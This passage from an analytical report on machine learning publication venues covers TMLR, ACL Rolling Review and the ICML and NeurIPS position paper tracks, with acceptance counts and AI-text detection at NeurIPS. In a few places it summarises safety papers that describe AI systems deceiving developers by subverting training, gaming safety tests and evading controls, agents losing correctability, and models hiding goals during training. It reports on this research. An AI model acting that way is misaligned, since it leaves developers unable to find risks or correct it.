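The seven wide-safety papers are on topics that main tracks have long accepted. *RPP* detects training examples that an attacker has poisoned, and *VLMGuard* detects malicious prompts. Two papers are about learning from private data. One proves how well a classifier trained on such data can perform, and the other, *Fed-SB*, fine-tunes language models across many devices. The remaining three are about robustness. *ASAT* detects inputs unlike the training data, *RESIST* makes decentralised training more resilient, and the last paper examines how misleading correlations in prompts affect models.

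Some of the papers with an unclear topic may matter more for narrow safety. *Beyond Semantics: The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Reasonless Intermediate Tokens* concerns the text a language model writes before its answer. If that text can improve the answer without making sense as reasoning, people who read it to supervise the model should be cautious. The title alone does not show whether the authors draw that conclusion. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores AI developers on how much they disclose, which is more relevant to overseeing companies than to overseeing their systems. Even if all seven unclear papers were about narrow safety, they would make up only 11% of the list.

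The 12 papers of unclear kind include several studies of how networks behave, such as *Understanding the Effects of Neuron Dominance in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and two with "limitations" in the title. Some may well report negative results, so the true share of negative results could be from zero to 19%. Replications have a separate route to NeurIPS through the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, and NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* tells authors not to enter a paper in both.

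The lack of surveys in the NeurIPS list is harder to explain away. At least five of the 110 or so August papers are surveys. At the same rate, the NeurIPS list would have about three, and the chance of it having none would be roughly 5%. This gives some reason to think that the selection favours conventional papers even more than TMLR does. But reviewers may think surveys make poor posters, survey authors may be less likely to apply, or August may have been an unusual month.

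### Whether the significance bar has returned

TMLR's founders removed significance from the acceptance decision, but the J2C Certification brings it back for anyone who wants to present at a large conference. A defender of the certification would say that significance should be judged at this stage, because posters take up space and attention and somebody has to choose among them, while online publication costs little. A careful but modest paper is still published, citable and open to anyone.

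That defence works as long as readers do not treat the certification as the real mark of acceptance. About 95% of TMLR papers now lack it, so its absence is little evidence against any one of them. The risk would grow if TMLR awarded it to, say, half its papers, because an employer might then reasonably suspect that the other half were weaker.

The certification does less for the kinds of work TMLR was supposed to help. A paper that reviewers consider fit for NeurIPS could probably have been accepted there anyway, although its authors may have preferred TMLR's timetable. A modest negative result gets no extra credit. An unusual conceptual paper might, if reviewers see its promise, but none of the 64 titles is an obvious example.

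### What is known about credit

There is hardly any evidence on how hiring and promotion committees treat TMLR papers. Nobody seems to have surveyed the committees or followed the careers of authors who chose TMLR over a conference. The available evidence is mostly anecdotal, with some indirect signs.

Cho and colleagues wrote from memory that some universities count only papers in certain databases. The Directory of Open Access Journals approved TMLR a day after Scopus did. Such approvals remove a formal obstacle, but we can't infer from them how much weight a committee gives a TMLR paper once it is allowed to count it.

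There is clearer evidence of what conference organisers think. The joint track takes any eligible JMLR paper but only certified TMLR papers, so its organisers don't treat acceptance by TMLR as enough on its own. This follows from TMLR's decision not to judge importance. The 2026 *Call for Journal-To-Conference Track* from AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, lists JMLR and four statistics journals as eligible but not TMLR, though the organisers may simply have wanted more statisticians. A hiring committee whose members also organise conferences may well take a similar view of TMLR.

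Authors' choices also suggest that TMLR papers earn less credit than NeurIPS papers. TMLR received less than a tenth as many submissions in all of 2024 as NeurIPS did for a single deadline in 2025. If the two earned equal credit, it would be surprising for so many authors to put up with NeurIPS's deadline and lower acceptance rate, though they may also go for the meeting or out of habit. Some researchers reportedly send TMLR the papers they expect conferences to reject as unimportant. Committee members who have heard this might mark a TMLR paper down, but how often they do is unknown.

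A J2C slot gives such authors a recognisable item for their CVs. But a committee that strictly counts conference publications would still not count the paper, because it does not appear in the proceedings. The slot is more likely to help with committees that read the whole CV, and those may have been willing to consider the TMLR paper anyway.

### ACL Rolling Review

Computational linguists have gone further in separating review from individual conferences. Authors who want to publish at the annual conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) or related conferences such as EMNLP submit to ACL Rolling Review. It started in 2021 with monthly cycles and has since switched to fewer, longer ones. A paper normally gets three reviews and an overall assessment from an area chair, but no final decision.

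The authors can then commit the paper to a conference, which means sending it to the organisers together with its reviews. The organisers decide without asking for new reviews. If they reject the paper, the authors can commit it to another conference with the same reviews, or revise it and enter it in a later cycle, where they can ask for the same reviewers. This lets reviews be reused, whereas the machine learning conferences discard them when they reject a paper.

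Conferences still set deadlines, however. Each one names the last cycle whose reviews it will accept, so authors who want to attend must submit by then. If they miss that cycle, they can submit a few months later and aim for the next suitable conference. This gives a group with a slow project some freedom, mainly because a late proof or experiment no longer means waiting for next year's submission date. But authors who want to attend a particular conference have the same incentive to rush as before.

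The system also needs enough reviewers and area chairs. In 2025 ACL Rolling Review made reviewing compulsory for most qualified authors, and highly irresponsible reviewers could lose the right to commit their own papers to the next conference. This did not solve the shortage, and in early 2026 submissions far outgrew the pool of area chairs. If all the qualified area chairs had taken part, each would have had about seven papers in January and 12 in May, which is close to the load at NeurIPS in 2025. At three reviews a paper, the May cycle would have needed about 51,000 reviews.

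Portable reviews should reduce the reviewing load, since a paper that moves between conferences need not be reviewed from scratch. But they cannot offset growth in submissions on this scale, and authors who receive poor reviews have good reason to ask for new reviewers. Easier resubmission may even bring in more papers, though the rise in submissions could equally come from a growing field or from authors using AI to write faster.

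ACL Rolling Review changes much less about what gets accepted. Reviewers score a paper on soundness and on how exciting they find it, then judge whether it is good enough for a conference. A careful but unexciting result is therefore at a disadvantage whenever it is submitted. The main concession to such work is Findings, a companion publication ACL introduced in 2020 for papers that organisers consider worth publishing but do not select for the main conference. Findings papers are archival, and some of their authors get to present them.

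ACL conferences also invite position papers, surveys and reproduction studies, which gives argument-driven work a better chance than it has had in most machine learning main tracks. The conferences set this policy themselves and could do the same with one deadline a year.

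## The ICML position paper track

ICML was the first large machine learning conference to give position papers their own track, which Kiri Wagstaff chaired in its first year. Wagstaff (2023) invited submissions in *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers* on 20 December 2023, with a deadline of 1 February, and published the review criteria on 10 January. Authors had six weeks to write a paper and could see the criteria for only the last three. The short schedule probably favoured people who already had an argument half written.

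ICML explained that many important contributions "do not fit the typical mold of a traditional conference research paper" because they discuss a trend or defend a view of the field. Under its main-track rules for the same year, ICML accepted only papers based on original research with novel theoretical or empirical results, so a paper with a good argument but no such result did not qualify. Those rules are stronger evidence that the main track excluded such work than the 2026 review form, which leaves some room for claims supported by reasoning alone.

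ICML's suggested topics in 2024 included the concerns of "the AI/AGI safety community". The 2025 and 2026 lists omit these concerns and mention regulation and ethics instead, though ICML did not intend the lists to be complete.

### The rules and how they changed

Position papers have the same deadline, eight-page limit and anonymous review as main-track papers. ICML has changed most of the other rules at least once.

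| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Starts with "Position Paper:" | Starts with "Position:" and states the position | As in 2025 |
| Section on alternative views | Not required | Required | Required |
| Section calling for action | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Encouraged |
| Criteria for reviewers | 6 | 7 | 8 |

In all three years, ICML has told authors to send new research that advocates no position to the main track. In 2025 it added that a position could favour a research direction but not a particular algorithm. It also required authors to answer at least one serious opposing view, which improves the argument but leaves less space for it. Two days before the deadline, ICML clarified that authors could not put this answer in an appendix.

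The original six criteria are a clear position, support, significance, potential for discussion, clear writing and engagement with earlier work. ICML added alternative views in 2025 and a call to action in 2026. The largest difference from the main-track form is that reviewers don't score originality. Support also replaces soundness. The main-track form emphasizes proofs and experiments, while a position paper can support its position with "clear reasoning and evidence where appropriate". Above all, reviewers decide whether the position is compelling and deserves more exposure, even if they disagree with it.

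Since a small change of wording in 2026, reviewers have judged whether a paper's *position*, rather than its *topic*, is important and likely to provoke useful discussion. This may also matter, because a paper that said something dull about an important subject could have scored well under the old wording.

In 2026, ICML also said that a position must be "non-obvious, falsifiable and defendable against credible alternatives". Falsifiability is hard to apply to arguments about future AI systems. In a 2025 position paper, Kulveit and colleagues argued that humanity could gradually lose its influence to AI, to the point of existential risk. They may be wrong, but no experiment today could show it. Such a paper is falsifiable if the word means that evidence could count against the claim in principle, but not if it means that somebody can test the claim now. ICML has not specified which it means.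 Falsifiability also isn't one of the eight criteria, so some reviewers may not consider it at all.

### Arguments that recommend nothing

The track does not suit every kind of argument-driven research. Since 2025 ICML has described a position paper as an argument about what should be done, generally with a scope wider than one research area. Hubinger and colleagues' paper on learned optimisation mainly explains how training might produce a model with a goal of its own. To fit the track, the paper would have to turn that explanation into a recommendation, perhaps that developers should not treat good behaviour during training as proof of good behaviour afterwards. It would also be limited to eight pages plus appendices.

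Christiano, Neyman and Xu would have more trouble fitting their work on heuristic arguments into the track. They could recommend that more researchers look for a theory of such reasoning, but a reviewer following the criteria would treat the main content of their paper, a list of properties such a theory should have, as background to that recommendation. ICML has opened a route for advocacy, which only partly overlaps with conceptual research.

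The track does little to help slow work either. It has one deadline a year, and researchers cannot send a revised version of a rejected paper back to the same reviewers, which TMLR allows.

### Submissions, acceptances and credit

ICML accepted 75 position papers in 2024. The 2025 and 2026 figures below come from lists of the accepted papers.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main-track papers accepted | Over 2,600 | 3,260 | 6,552 |
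| Main-track acceptance rate | 27.5% | 27% | 26.6% |
| Position papers accepted | 75 | 73 | 215 |
| Position papers as a share of all accepted papers | About 3% | 2% | 3% |

ICML does not appear to have published the number of position papers submitted in any year, so the track's acceptance rate is unknown. In 2024 ICML expected it to be similar to the main track's. If it was similar every year, ICML received roughly 270 position papers in both 2024 and 2025, and about 810 in 2026. These are guesses, and they would change a lot if the track was stricter or more lenient than the main track. We do know that accepted position papers nearly tripled between 2025 and 2026, while accepted main-track papers doubled.

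ICML also made the track easier to enter by exempting position papers in 2025 and 2026 from the rule that authors must supply a reviewer. This helps authors from outside machine learning, such as lawyers and economists, who might not be qualified to review. But it also means that the track adds reviewing work without guaranteeing more reviewers, which will matter more if the track keeps growing.

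Position papers earn their authors the same formal credit as main-track papers. They appear in the proceedings, unlike journal papers presented at conferences, and ICML promised in 2024 to select them for talks in the same proportion. In 2025 there were 12 talks on position papers, one for every six accepted. ICML had 144 talks and more than 2,600 papers in 2024, or about one talk for every 18 papers. The figures are from different years, but nothing in them suggests that organisers treat position papers as second-class. Hiring committees might do so, since the word "Position" at the start of the title makes these papers easy to pick out.

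### Counting the 2025 and 2026 papers

The 2025 list is *42nd ICML 2025* (2025) from dblp, an online computer science bibliography. It lists 73 papers by title only. The kind of paper is unclear from the title in eight cases, and the topic is unclear in ten.

| Kind (2025) | Narrow safety | Other wide safety | Neither | Topic unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument or conceptual analysis | 1 | 9 | 45 | 10 | 65 |
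| Negative result or replication | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation or synthesis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conventional | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kind unclear | 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 2 | 9 | 52 | 10 | 73 |

The version of ICML's 2026 programme that was online before the July conference listed 215 papers with abstracts. The labels for kind and topic are based on titles and abstracts. The kind is unclear for 24 papers and the topic for 14, including one paper counted in both groups.

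Reading abstracts makes the labels better informed but harder to assign, because many position papers contain experiments. In the table, a paper counts as an argument if its experiments only illustrate a case made by reasoning. It counts as conventional if the abstract is mostly about a new result, or if its position is that people should adopt a benchmark, metric or system its authors have just built. If argument and experiments seem to matter equally, the kind is unclear.

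| Kind (2026) | Narrow safety | Other wide safety | Neither | Topic unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument or conceptual analysis | 16 | 17 | 131 | 12 | 176 |
| Negative result or replication | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Explanation or synthesis | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Conventional | 1 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 12 |
| Kind unclear | 1 | 3 | 19 | 1 | 24 |
| Total | 18 | 20 | 163 | 14 | 215 |

Arguments make up 82% of the 2026 list, but there were none in the sample of 32 TMLR papers or among the 64 TMLR papers at NeurIPS. Another reader would label some papers differently, but the contrast would remain. The track therefore meets the second condition for opening room, at least for arguments that recommend something.

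Narrow safety makes up only 8% of the 2026 list. The 2025 share appears to be 3%, but titles are a poor guide to topic. Three of the 2025 titles contain "AI safety" without showing whether the papers are about loss of control or, say, the effect of AI on jobs. If every paper with an unclear topic were about narrow safety, the shares would be 16% in 2025 and 15% in 2026. So the share may not have grown, although the number of papers almost certainly has, from at most 12 to at least 18.

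Several of those 18 papers are about how developers collect people's preferences and train models on them, and about half a dozen deal with AI systems that might deceive people or resist correction. In *Preparing for AI Systems That Deceive Developers*, Duan, Pan and colleagues divide deception of developers into subverting training, gaming safety tests and evading controls. They argue that developers should prioritize it because a deceived developer cannot reliably find or fix any other risk. Wang, Dorchen and Jin argue that safety work on self-improving agents focuses too much on an agent's current behavior. An agent that rewrites itself to perform better could lose its ability to learn from correction, so they want developers to enforce a minimum level of teachability.

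The track also publishes criticism of safety research. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues argue that studies of deception and similar behaviour often read too much into what a model does, because the concepts are vague and the experiments fragile. They propose graded levels of evidence and a checklist. A main-track reviewer could reasonably have questioned whether the paper contained a new result.

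Negative results mostly enter the track indirectly, through papers that interpret failures reported elsewhere. Peng, Movva and colleagues, for example, responded to disappointing findings about sparse autoencoders, such as Google DeepMind's. They argue that sparse autoencoders may be poor at acting on known concepts but are good at discovering unknown ones, and that this explains why some studies succeeded and others failed.

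Seven of the 2026 papers are about peer review. Shah proposes that conferences check papers for correctness, publish all the sound ones, and then use community ratings to choose which to present. TMLR and the joint conference track together already do something close to this, but Shah's proposal would have a much wider group make the selection. Lotfi and colleagues argue that benchmarks eliminate ideas that look uncompetitive at first, and call for long-term funding and protected venues for work that cannot yet be compared with anything else.

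### An argument about alignment

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, by Jha, Švarc and Bagiński, is the kind of paper ICML created the track for. According to the abstract published by ICML, it identifies three concepts of alignment in the machine learning literature and connects each to the research programme behind it. The authors argue that a realistic intervention can advance alignment in one sense while setting it back in another. They trace the conflict to differences in threat models (ideas about what might go wrong and how), methods and values.

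Suppose a developer trains a model to follow users' instructions more closely. A researcher who thinks alignment means doing what the user wants would call this progress. A researcher who worries about malicious users would call it a step back, unless the model also learned to refuse them. A researcher who worries that the model has a hidden goal would learn little from the change, because such a model would also have reason to obey during training.

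To address this, the authors want researchers to separate the ideal of alignment from the "alignment proxies" that experiments measure, describe more precisely which harms they have in mind and where these come from, and state the non-technical assumptions behind their own idea of alignment. This gives reviewers a call to action to judge, and following it would take researchers very little effort.

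The paper is weakest on significance. One good example would show that interventions can conflict, but not that they do so often enough to change how people work. A critic could reply that most broad research terms cover competing aims and that specialists usually know which one they mean. Answering this would require a survey of actual interventions, which is closer to main-track research. But the main track would probably have rejected the paper as it stands, because a conceptual distinction is not a novel result in the usual sense.

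### A metric for game worlds

Cao's *Profiling Game Worlds by Transition Complexity* is much closer to a conventional paper. It concerns models that learn to predict what a game will do next. Researchers compare these models without measuring how predictable each game is, so a high score may only mean that the game was easy. Cao proposes the Transition Complexity Profile, a set of measurements that describe how hard a game is to predict.

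The profile covers three sources of difficulty. The first is branching, or how many different things could happen next, which is often measured by entropy. If a fair die decides the next state, the entropy is log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. In chess, once we know the move, the next position is certain and the entropy is zero. The second source is the other players, whose choices make even chess hard to predict two moves ahead. The third is how far back in time or across the map a model must look, for instance to remember that the player picked up a key ten minutes ago.

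All of this depends on the model's input. A single image of a ball in flight doesn't show which way the ball is moving, so several next images are possible. Adding the previous image shows the direction and removes most of the uncertainty. Cao therefore wants each profile to come with a description of the model's input, the situations sampled and the computing budget for the measurement.

The position is that benchmark designers should publish this profile as standard and that papers in the area should have to report it. This resembles ICML's example of what does not belong in the track, a paper claiming that "everyone should use my new and better learning algorithm". The rules also require the title to state a position, and Cao's doesn't. At least ten of the 215 titles, including *Towards Responsible Evaluation for Text-to-Speech*, name a subject instead of making a claim.

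The paper can reasonably be defended as a position paper because a standard for reporting results is not an algorithm, and ICML has explicitly welcomed proposals to change how researchers evaluate their work. But main-track reviewers would probably want the profile measured on many games, with evidence that it predicts which ones are hard for models. According to the abstract, the paper only outlines where common types of game would fall. The position label may therefore have helped a method that nobody had tested thoroughly, and the track was not meant to correct the exclusion of such work.

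### Objections to the track

By the count above, authors occasionally relabel ordinary research as a position to get it accepted, an objection that papers like Cao's invite. The 12 conventional papers make up 6% of the 2026 list, and adding all 24 papers whose kind is unclear would raise the share to 17%. The 12 include a benchmark for whether AI tutors give in to confident students, a computing environment for AI agents and a theorem about when biologists can match cells measured before and after a treatment.

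ICML's organisers seem to have noticed the problem. In their 2026 call, they discouraged technical work with only a little advocacy added and unsupported opinion pieces. Nobody can say how well this worked without seeing the rejected papers.

Unsupported opinion is a more basic worry, because a persuasive paper can be wrong and the review process doesn't test its conclusion. ICML has responded by requiring authors to answer their opponents and, since 2026, to make falsifiable claims. Some authors are clearly trying to meet the new requirement. Perez-Ortiz, for instance, claims that AI systems built without regard to systemic consequences are more likely to worsen systemic instability than to reduce it, and presents this claim as falsifiable. But no evidence can settle it until people agree on how to measure systemic instability, which may be harder than testing the claim.

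Other positions are easier to check. Ge, Bastani and Bastani argue that AI capabilities are not growing exponentially. They fitted an S-shaped curve to data from METR, which estimates how long a task AI systems can complete, measured by the time it takes a skilled person. They found that growth had already passed the point after which it slows down. METR's "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. Its "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (May 2026) gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at least 16 hours, three times as long. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, but the increase does not look like a slowdown. The paper's more modest point, that forecasts from such data are fragile, could still be right.

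ICML can also expose opinions to challenge by accepting papers that disagree. In July 2026 it put two papers on AI in peer review in the same poster session. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, by Baumann and colleagues, reports that AI reviewers agree with one another too much and that authors can raise their papers' scores by having a language model rewrite them. *The AI Imperative: Scaling High-Quality Peer Review in Machine Learning*, by Wei and colleagues, argues for using AI to check facts and assist human reviewers without replacing them. The two papers are less opposed than their titles suggest.

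The track may also favour well-known authors, since readers might give an opinion more weight when they know whose it is. Anonymous review should limit this, but ICML lets authors post papers online under their own names before the decision, and a reviewer may recognise a distinctive argument that has already circulated. ICML's advice against publicising a paper during review only partly solves this problem.

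At least two researchers are each named on four of the 215 papers accepted in 2026, but 35 of the papers have a single author, so people clearly do not need a large team to get in. Neither figure shows whether reviewers favoured famous names, because prominent researchers may submit more papers or better ones. ICML could learn more by comparing acceptance rates for papers that were already online under their authors' names with rates for papers that were not.

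## The NeurIPS position paper track

NeurIPS opened a position paper track in 2025, a year after ICML. In *NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*, its chairs, Engelhardt and Rudin (2025), wanted researchers to discuss how their methods affect science and society, and asked which open problems deserved more or less attention. In the call for papers, NeurIPS (2025) adopted most of ICML's rules, including nearly all its criteria for reviewers and the publication of accepted papers in the proceedings. The main difference was that NeurIPS accepted far fewer papers.

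### Forty papers out of nearly 700

The NeurIPS position paper track received nearly 700 submissions in 2025, considered 496 of them in full and accepted 40. That is about 8% of those considered in full, a third of the main track's acceptance rate that year. ICML accepted 73 position papers the same year.

In June, Engelhardt and Gorman (2025) reported in *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track* that the chairs had desk-rejected 140 of 657 submissions, or 21%. The chairs screened every paper by hand and checked each desk rejection twice. They rejected some papers because they had trouble understanding the argument, or because the title didn't reflect it. Others were "semi-technical", the chairs' term for papers in which researchers argued that everyone should use a method they had developed and offered benchmark results as evidence. Cao's paper on profiling game worlds, which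 ICML accepted in 2026, might well have failed this check. NeurIPS seems to have separated advocacy from ordinary research more strictly than ICML did.

The 8% is a share of the papers that survived desk rejection, so desk rejections don't explain it. The chairs said they deliberately chose fewer papers to give each one more attention, with new presentation formats and advice on communicating its message. One result was NeurIPS's *Oral 4C Position Paper Panels* (2025), a one-hour session in which six of the papers shared two moderated panels. That is ten minutes per paper, which is not obviously more than an ordinary talk, though a panel lets authors respond to one another.

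This policy was bad for specialised arguments. The chairs admitted that they had rejected some excellent papers because understanding them took expertise that might limit broader engagement. A conceptual paper on heuristic arguments, the theory that Christiano, Neyman and Xu hoped somebody would find, would have faced this problem however good it was. Authors complained that the track was exclusive and lacked diverse viewpoints. The chairs stood by their decision for 2025 but recommended that future tracks have the resources to accept more papers.

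### Review without a rebuttal

Authors could not reply to their reviewers in 2025. The chairs explained in NeurIPS's *What's Next on the Position Paper Track* (2025) that rebuttals mostly clear up misunderstandings about experiments, which position papers are not judged on. They wanted any debate about substance to happen in public. They later added that, according to a growing body of research, rebuttals can be biased and can expose reviewers to bullying.

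Authors filled in a survey instead of writing a rebuttal, and could use it to say how they would change the paper in response to the reviews. They could also request adjudication if they suspected a reviewer of misconduct. Adjudication was not meant to change scores, but area chairs could read the requests and the survey answers before making their recommendations.

The argument about experiments is weak. A reviewer can misread a premise as easily as a table of results, and if a paper consists of one chain of reasoning, a single misreading may get it rejected. Often only the author will notice the mistake, and a public debate after the decision comes too late to help.

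NeurIPS also had trouble getting reviews. The following year's chairs reported that around 35% of reviewers had been unresponsive (NeurIPS, 2026). If a track assigns three reviewers to each paper and each has a 35% chance of not responding, only 27% of papers (0.65³) will get all three reviews. To get an average of three reviews per paper, the chairs would have to assign between four and five reviewers to each. They had not planned for this and needed many emergency reviewers.

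Decisions therefore came late. The August schedule set them for 18 September, the call for papers gave 25 September, and NeurIPS published its account of the results on 2 October. A delay of a week or two can make authors miss another conference's deadline. The chairs had emailed authors suggesting that they prepare their papers for other conferences before hearing the outcome, but some still missed the chance to resubmit.

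### What the 2025 track published

The counting rule can be applied to seven of the 40 accepted papers. Six were on the December panels, and their labels are based on their titles and the summaries in the conference programme. The seventh is a poster that Brunelle picked out as interesting in *NeurIPS 2025*, a blogger's notes on the conference, and its label is based on the title alone. All seven are arguments, and the topic of one is unclear.

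| Title | Topic |
|---|---|
| Stop the Nonconsensual Use of Nude Images in Research | Other wide safety |
| Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation | Other wide safety |
| Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think | Other wide safety |
| Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers | Neither |
| Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track | Neither |
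| Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration | Neither |
| NeurIPS Should Lead Scientific Consensus on AI Policy | Unclear |

The three wide-safety papers concern consent and privacy. (Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model.) None of the seven papers is clearly about narrow safety, but we can infer very little from this. The organisers did not choose papers for the panels at random, and even a random sample of seven would contain no narrow-safety papers more than half the time if 8% of the accepted papers were about narrow safety, as at ICML in 2026.

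Yang, Li and Liu (2026) classified far more papers, using different labels, in *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks*. They collected 191 submissions to the two tracks, including all 40 papers NeurIPS accepted and 55 it rejected. A language model read each paper three times and sorted it by its main claim. A "reformist" paper proposes changing something researchers already do, such as how they use a benchmark. A "normative" paper proposes a direction the field is not yet pursuing. At NeurIPS, 70.5% of the papers were reformist and 23.2% normative, compared with 79.2% and 11.5% at ICML. A human annotator who couldn't see the model's labels agreed with 81% of them.

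Yang and colleagues want the tracks to ask for more papers that set a new direction. This matters for long-horizon research, which usually has to start with one. But their historical comparison does not support putting much weight on the share of normative papers. They looked at well-known papers that changed the field, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out five problems and suggested experiments on each. None of these papers was normative by their own rubric. They recognise this and instead base their case on what the papers gave other researchers to build on, such as a new benchmark or a programme of experiments. But they chose the examples knowing that they had succeeded, and plenty of forgotten papers may have offered such things too.

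Reviewers in the two tracks did not visibly mark authors down for relying on argument alone. Yang and colleagues converted both conferences' ratings to a ten-point scale and found averages of 6.29 for normative papers and 6.24 for reformist ones. The 24 papers with no dataset, benchmark, measurement or proposed experiment averaged 6.51, slightly above most of the others. Few authors relied on argument alone, however, and 46% of the papers presented a measurement study.

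The main weakness of this evidence is that most of the rejected papers are missing. NeurIPS rejected 456 papers after considering them in full, but the audit includes only 55 (12%) because papers that authors withdrew are not public. If bold papers with bad reviews were withdrawn more often than others, a penalty for boldness would not show up in the audit.

Only one of the 191 papers explicitly stated what observation would undermine its position, which is relevant to ICML's 2026 demand for falsifiable positions. The model classified every paper as one from which a reader could work out a testable claim, but that standard is very permissive.

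### The 2026 rules

NeurIPS brought the track closer to the rest of the conference in 2026. It gave position papers the same deadline and decision date as the main track and restored the discussion between authors and reviewers, which ran for a week from 27 July. Reviewers who were late reviewing position papers could have the reviews of their own submissions withheld, even in other tracks.

The chairs also responded to complaints that the 2025 track had been biased against technical topics. They said part of the explanation was that they had desk-rejected many papers that really advertised a method. But they accepted that the reviewers' expertise might have been too similar, and began to recruit from a pool shared with the other tracks. They gave "Bayesian learning is crucial for LLMs" as an example of a position they would welcome.

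The 2026 call puts more weight on how well a paper argues for its position and less on whether people will want to discuss it (NeurIPS, 2026). Authors can use reasoning, experiments, a synthesis of the literature or methods from other disciplines. They can write for a specialised group instead of the whole conference, which removes one of the main obstacles a technical safety argument would have faced in 2025. NeurIPS encourages a section on opposing views but, unlike ICML, does not require one.

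Two of the new requirements could cause trouble for arguments about future AI. The call requires claims about machine learning systems to be "grounded in appropriate technical research", and it says that an urgent or important position does not excuse a lack of rigour. The second requirement is reasonable, but the first is harder to satisfy when the systems do not exist yet. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues could have cited research on how training works, but not a study of a model with a hidden goal. A reviewer would have to decide whether reasoning from known facts about training was enough grounding.

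Authors must also explain, in up to 250 words, why their paper belongs in this track and not another. NeurIPS may reject a position paper for clearly meeting another track's criteria, and authors cannot switch tracks or submit to two at once. The choice is easy for most papers but harder for a conceptual paper with a small experiment. Main-track reviewers might find the experiment too slight, while the position chairs might think the paper belongs in the main track, and authors who guess wrong lose a submission cycle.

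### Detecting papers written by AI

Submissions rose by almost half in 2026, to 969. The chairs had expected AI to write some of them. Their policy let authors use AI in their research but required humans to write the paper, using AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. Authors had to declare how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule. Reviewers had to promise not to write their reviews with AI.

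In June, the chairs explained how they had checked papers for AI-generated text (NeurIPS, 2026). They used Pangram, a commercial detector, which divides a text into windows of about 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each window contains AI-generated text. Pangram flags windows with a probability above 0.75, and a paper's score is the percentage of its windows that are flagged. A 6,000-word paper has about 20 windows. It can score 100% even if AI did not write every word, because AI-generated text in part of a window can be enough to trigger the flag.

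Pangram gave 273 of the 969 submissions (28.2%) a score of 100%, up from 8.2% of position papers in 2025. The chairs also tested papers from FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency whose papers often resemble position papers. None of the 159 papers accepted there in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, scored 50% or higher.

The chairs worried that long windows might exaggerate AI use, so they repeated the analysis with windows of about 100 words. A 6,000-word paper then has about 60 windows, and one AI-written paragraph affects only one or two of them. However, the detector misses more AI-written text with shorter windows. Ten position papers that the chairs had generated with ChatGPT all scored 100% with the default windows but averaged 91% with the shorter ones, and three scored below 90%. The share of real submissions that scored at least 90% fell from 42.7% to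 12.7%.

They then checked whether the detector would flag permitted editing. They took a 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT papers and had a language model process it in various ways. Pangram flagged none of the passages after permitted editing, such as proofreading, and flagged those that clearly broke the rule, such as text the model had written from a one-sentence plan. It never flagged a passage when the model had completed only the last 20% or less.

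The chairs based their decisions on the scores from the shorter windows, together with other evidence about the authors.

| Score | Further condition | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | Desk rejection | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had submitted several solo papers, at least one above this score, or had another desk rejection | Desk rejection | 79 |
| 50% or more | Authors denied using AI or declared nothing | Desk rejection | 22 |
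| 80% to just under 90% | None | Request for proof | 123 |

The 178 desk rejections made up 18.4% of submissions, and authors normally could not appeal. The 123 requests for proof made up 12.7%. The chairs also report that 12.7% of papers scored 90% or more with the shorter windows, but these are different papers, because those that received requests for proof all scored below 90%.

Authors asked for proof had until 15 June to supply an online version history of the paper. They had to identify a draft from before they used AI, another from just after the largest AI edits, and the final version. They also had to show that AI had added no new substance and that humans had checked the result. The call for papers had not told authors to keep such a history, so an author who had followed the rule but worked in a single file might have had little to show. The chairs said they might consider equivalent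 evidence.

The chairs were more lenient than their rule required. With the shorter windows, 62.3% of submissions, or about 600 papers, scored at least 50%, but only 301 faced a rejection or a request for proof. The other 300 or so must have declared some use of AI and scored below 80%. A paper with 60% of its windows flagged went to review if its authors had admitted using AI, but was rejected if they had denied it. This rewards honesty, but reviewers probably still read many papers that AI had largely written.

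### How many rejections were mistakes

According to the chairs, internal and external audits had found that Pangram wrongly flags human text less than 0.1% of the time. Sceptics about AI detectors reply that such audits tend to compare old human writing with the output of a few models, so near-perfect results do not show how a detector will do on real submissions. Nobody has measured the error rate that matters for this track, which is the chance that the chairs' thresholds would reject a paper that had followed the policy.

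We can still work out what different rates would imply. The chairs rejected 178 of the 969 papers outright, leaving 791. In the worst case for the policy, all 791 were compliant. If the thresholds reject a fraction *f* of compliant papers, then these 791 are a fraction 1 − *f* of all compliant papers, and the expected number of wrongful rejections is 791 × *f* / (1 − *f*).

| Assumed error rate | Wrongful rejections, at most | Share of the 178 |
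|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 8 | 4% |
| 5% | 42 | 23% |
| 10% | 88 | 49% |

The 159 FAccT papers from 2022 produced no errors. If the true error rate were above about 1.9%, this would happen less than 5% of the time, and a rate of 1.9% corresponds to at most 15 wrongful rejections. An error rate of 10% therefore looks implausible for people who write without AI. The rise from 8.2% to 28.2% in a year also points to a real change in how authors write.

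There is less evidence about false flags for authors who used AI in ways the policy allowed. The chairs tested ten passages for each kind of use, and a detector with a 25% error rate would still give no false flags in ten passages about one time in 18. A whole paper is less likely to be falsely flagged than a single passage, since at least half its windows must be flagged, but the errors may not be independent. If Pangram misclassifies one window because of the author's style, it may misclassify most of the others for the same reason.

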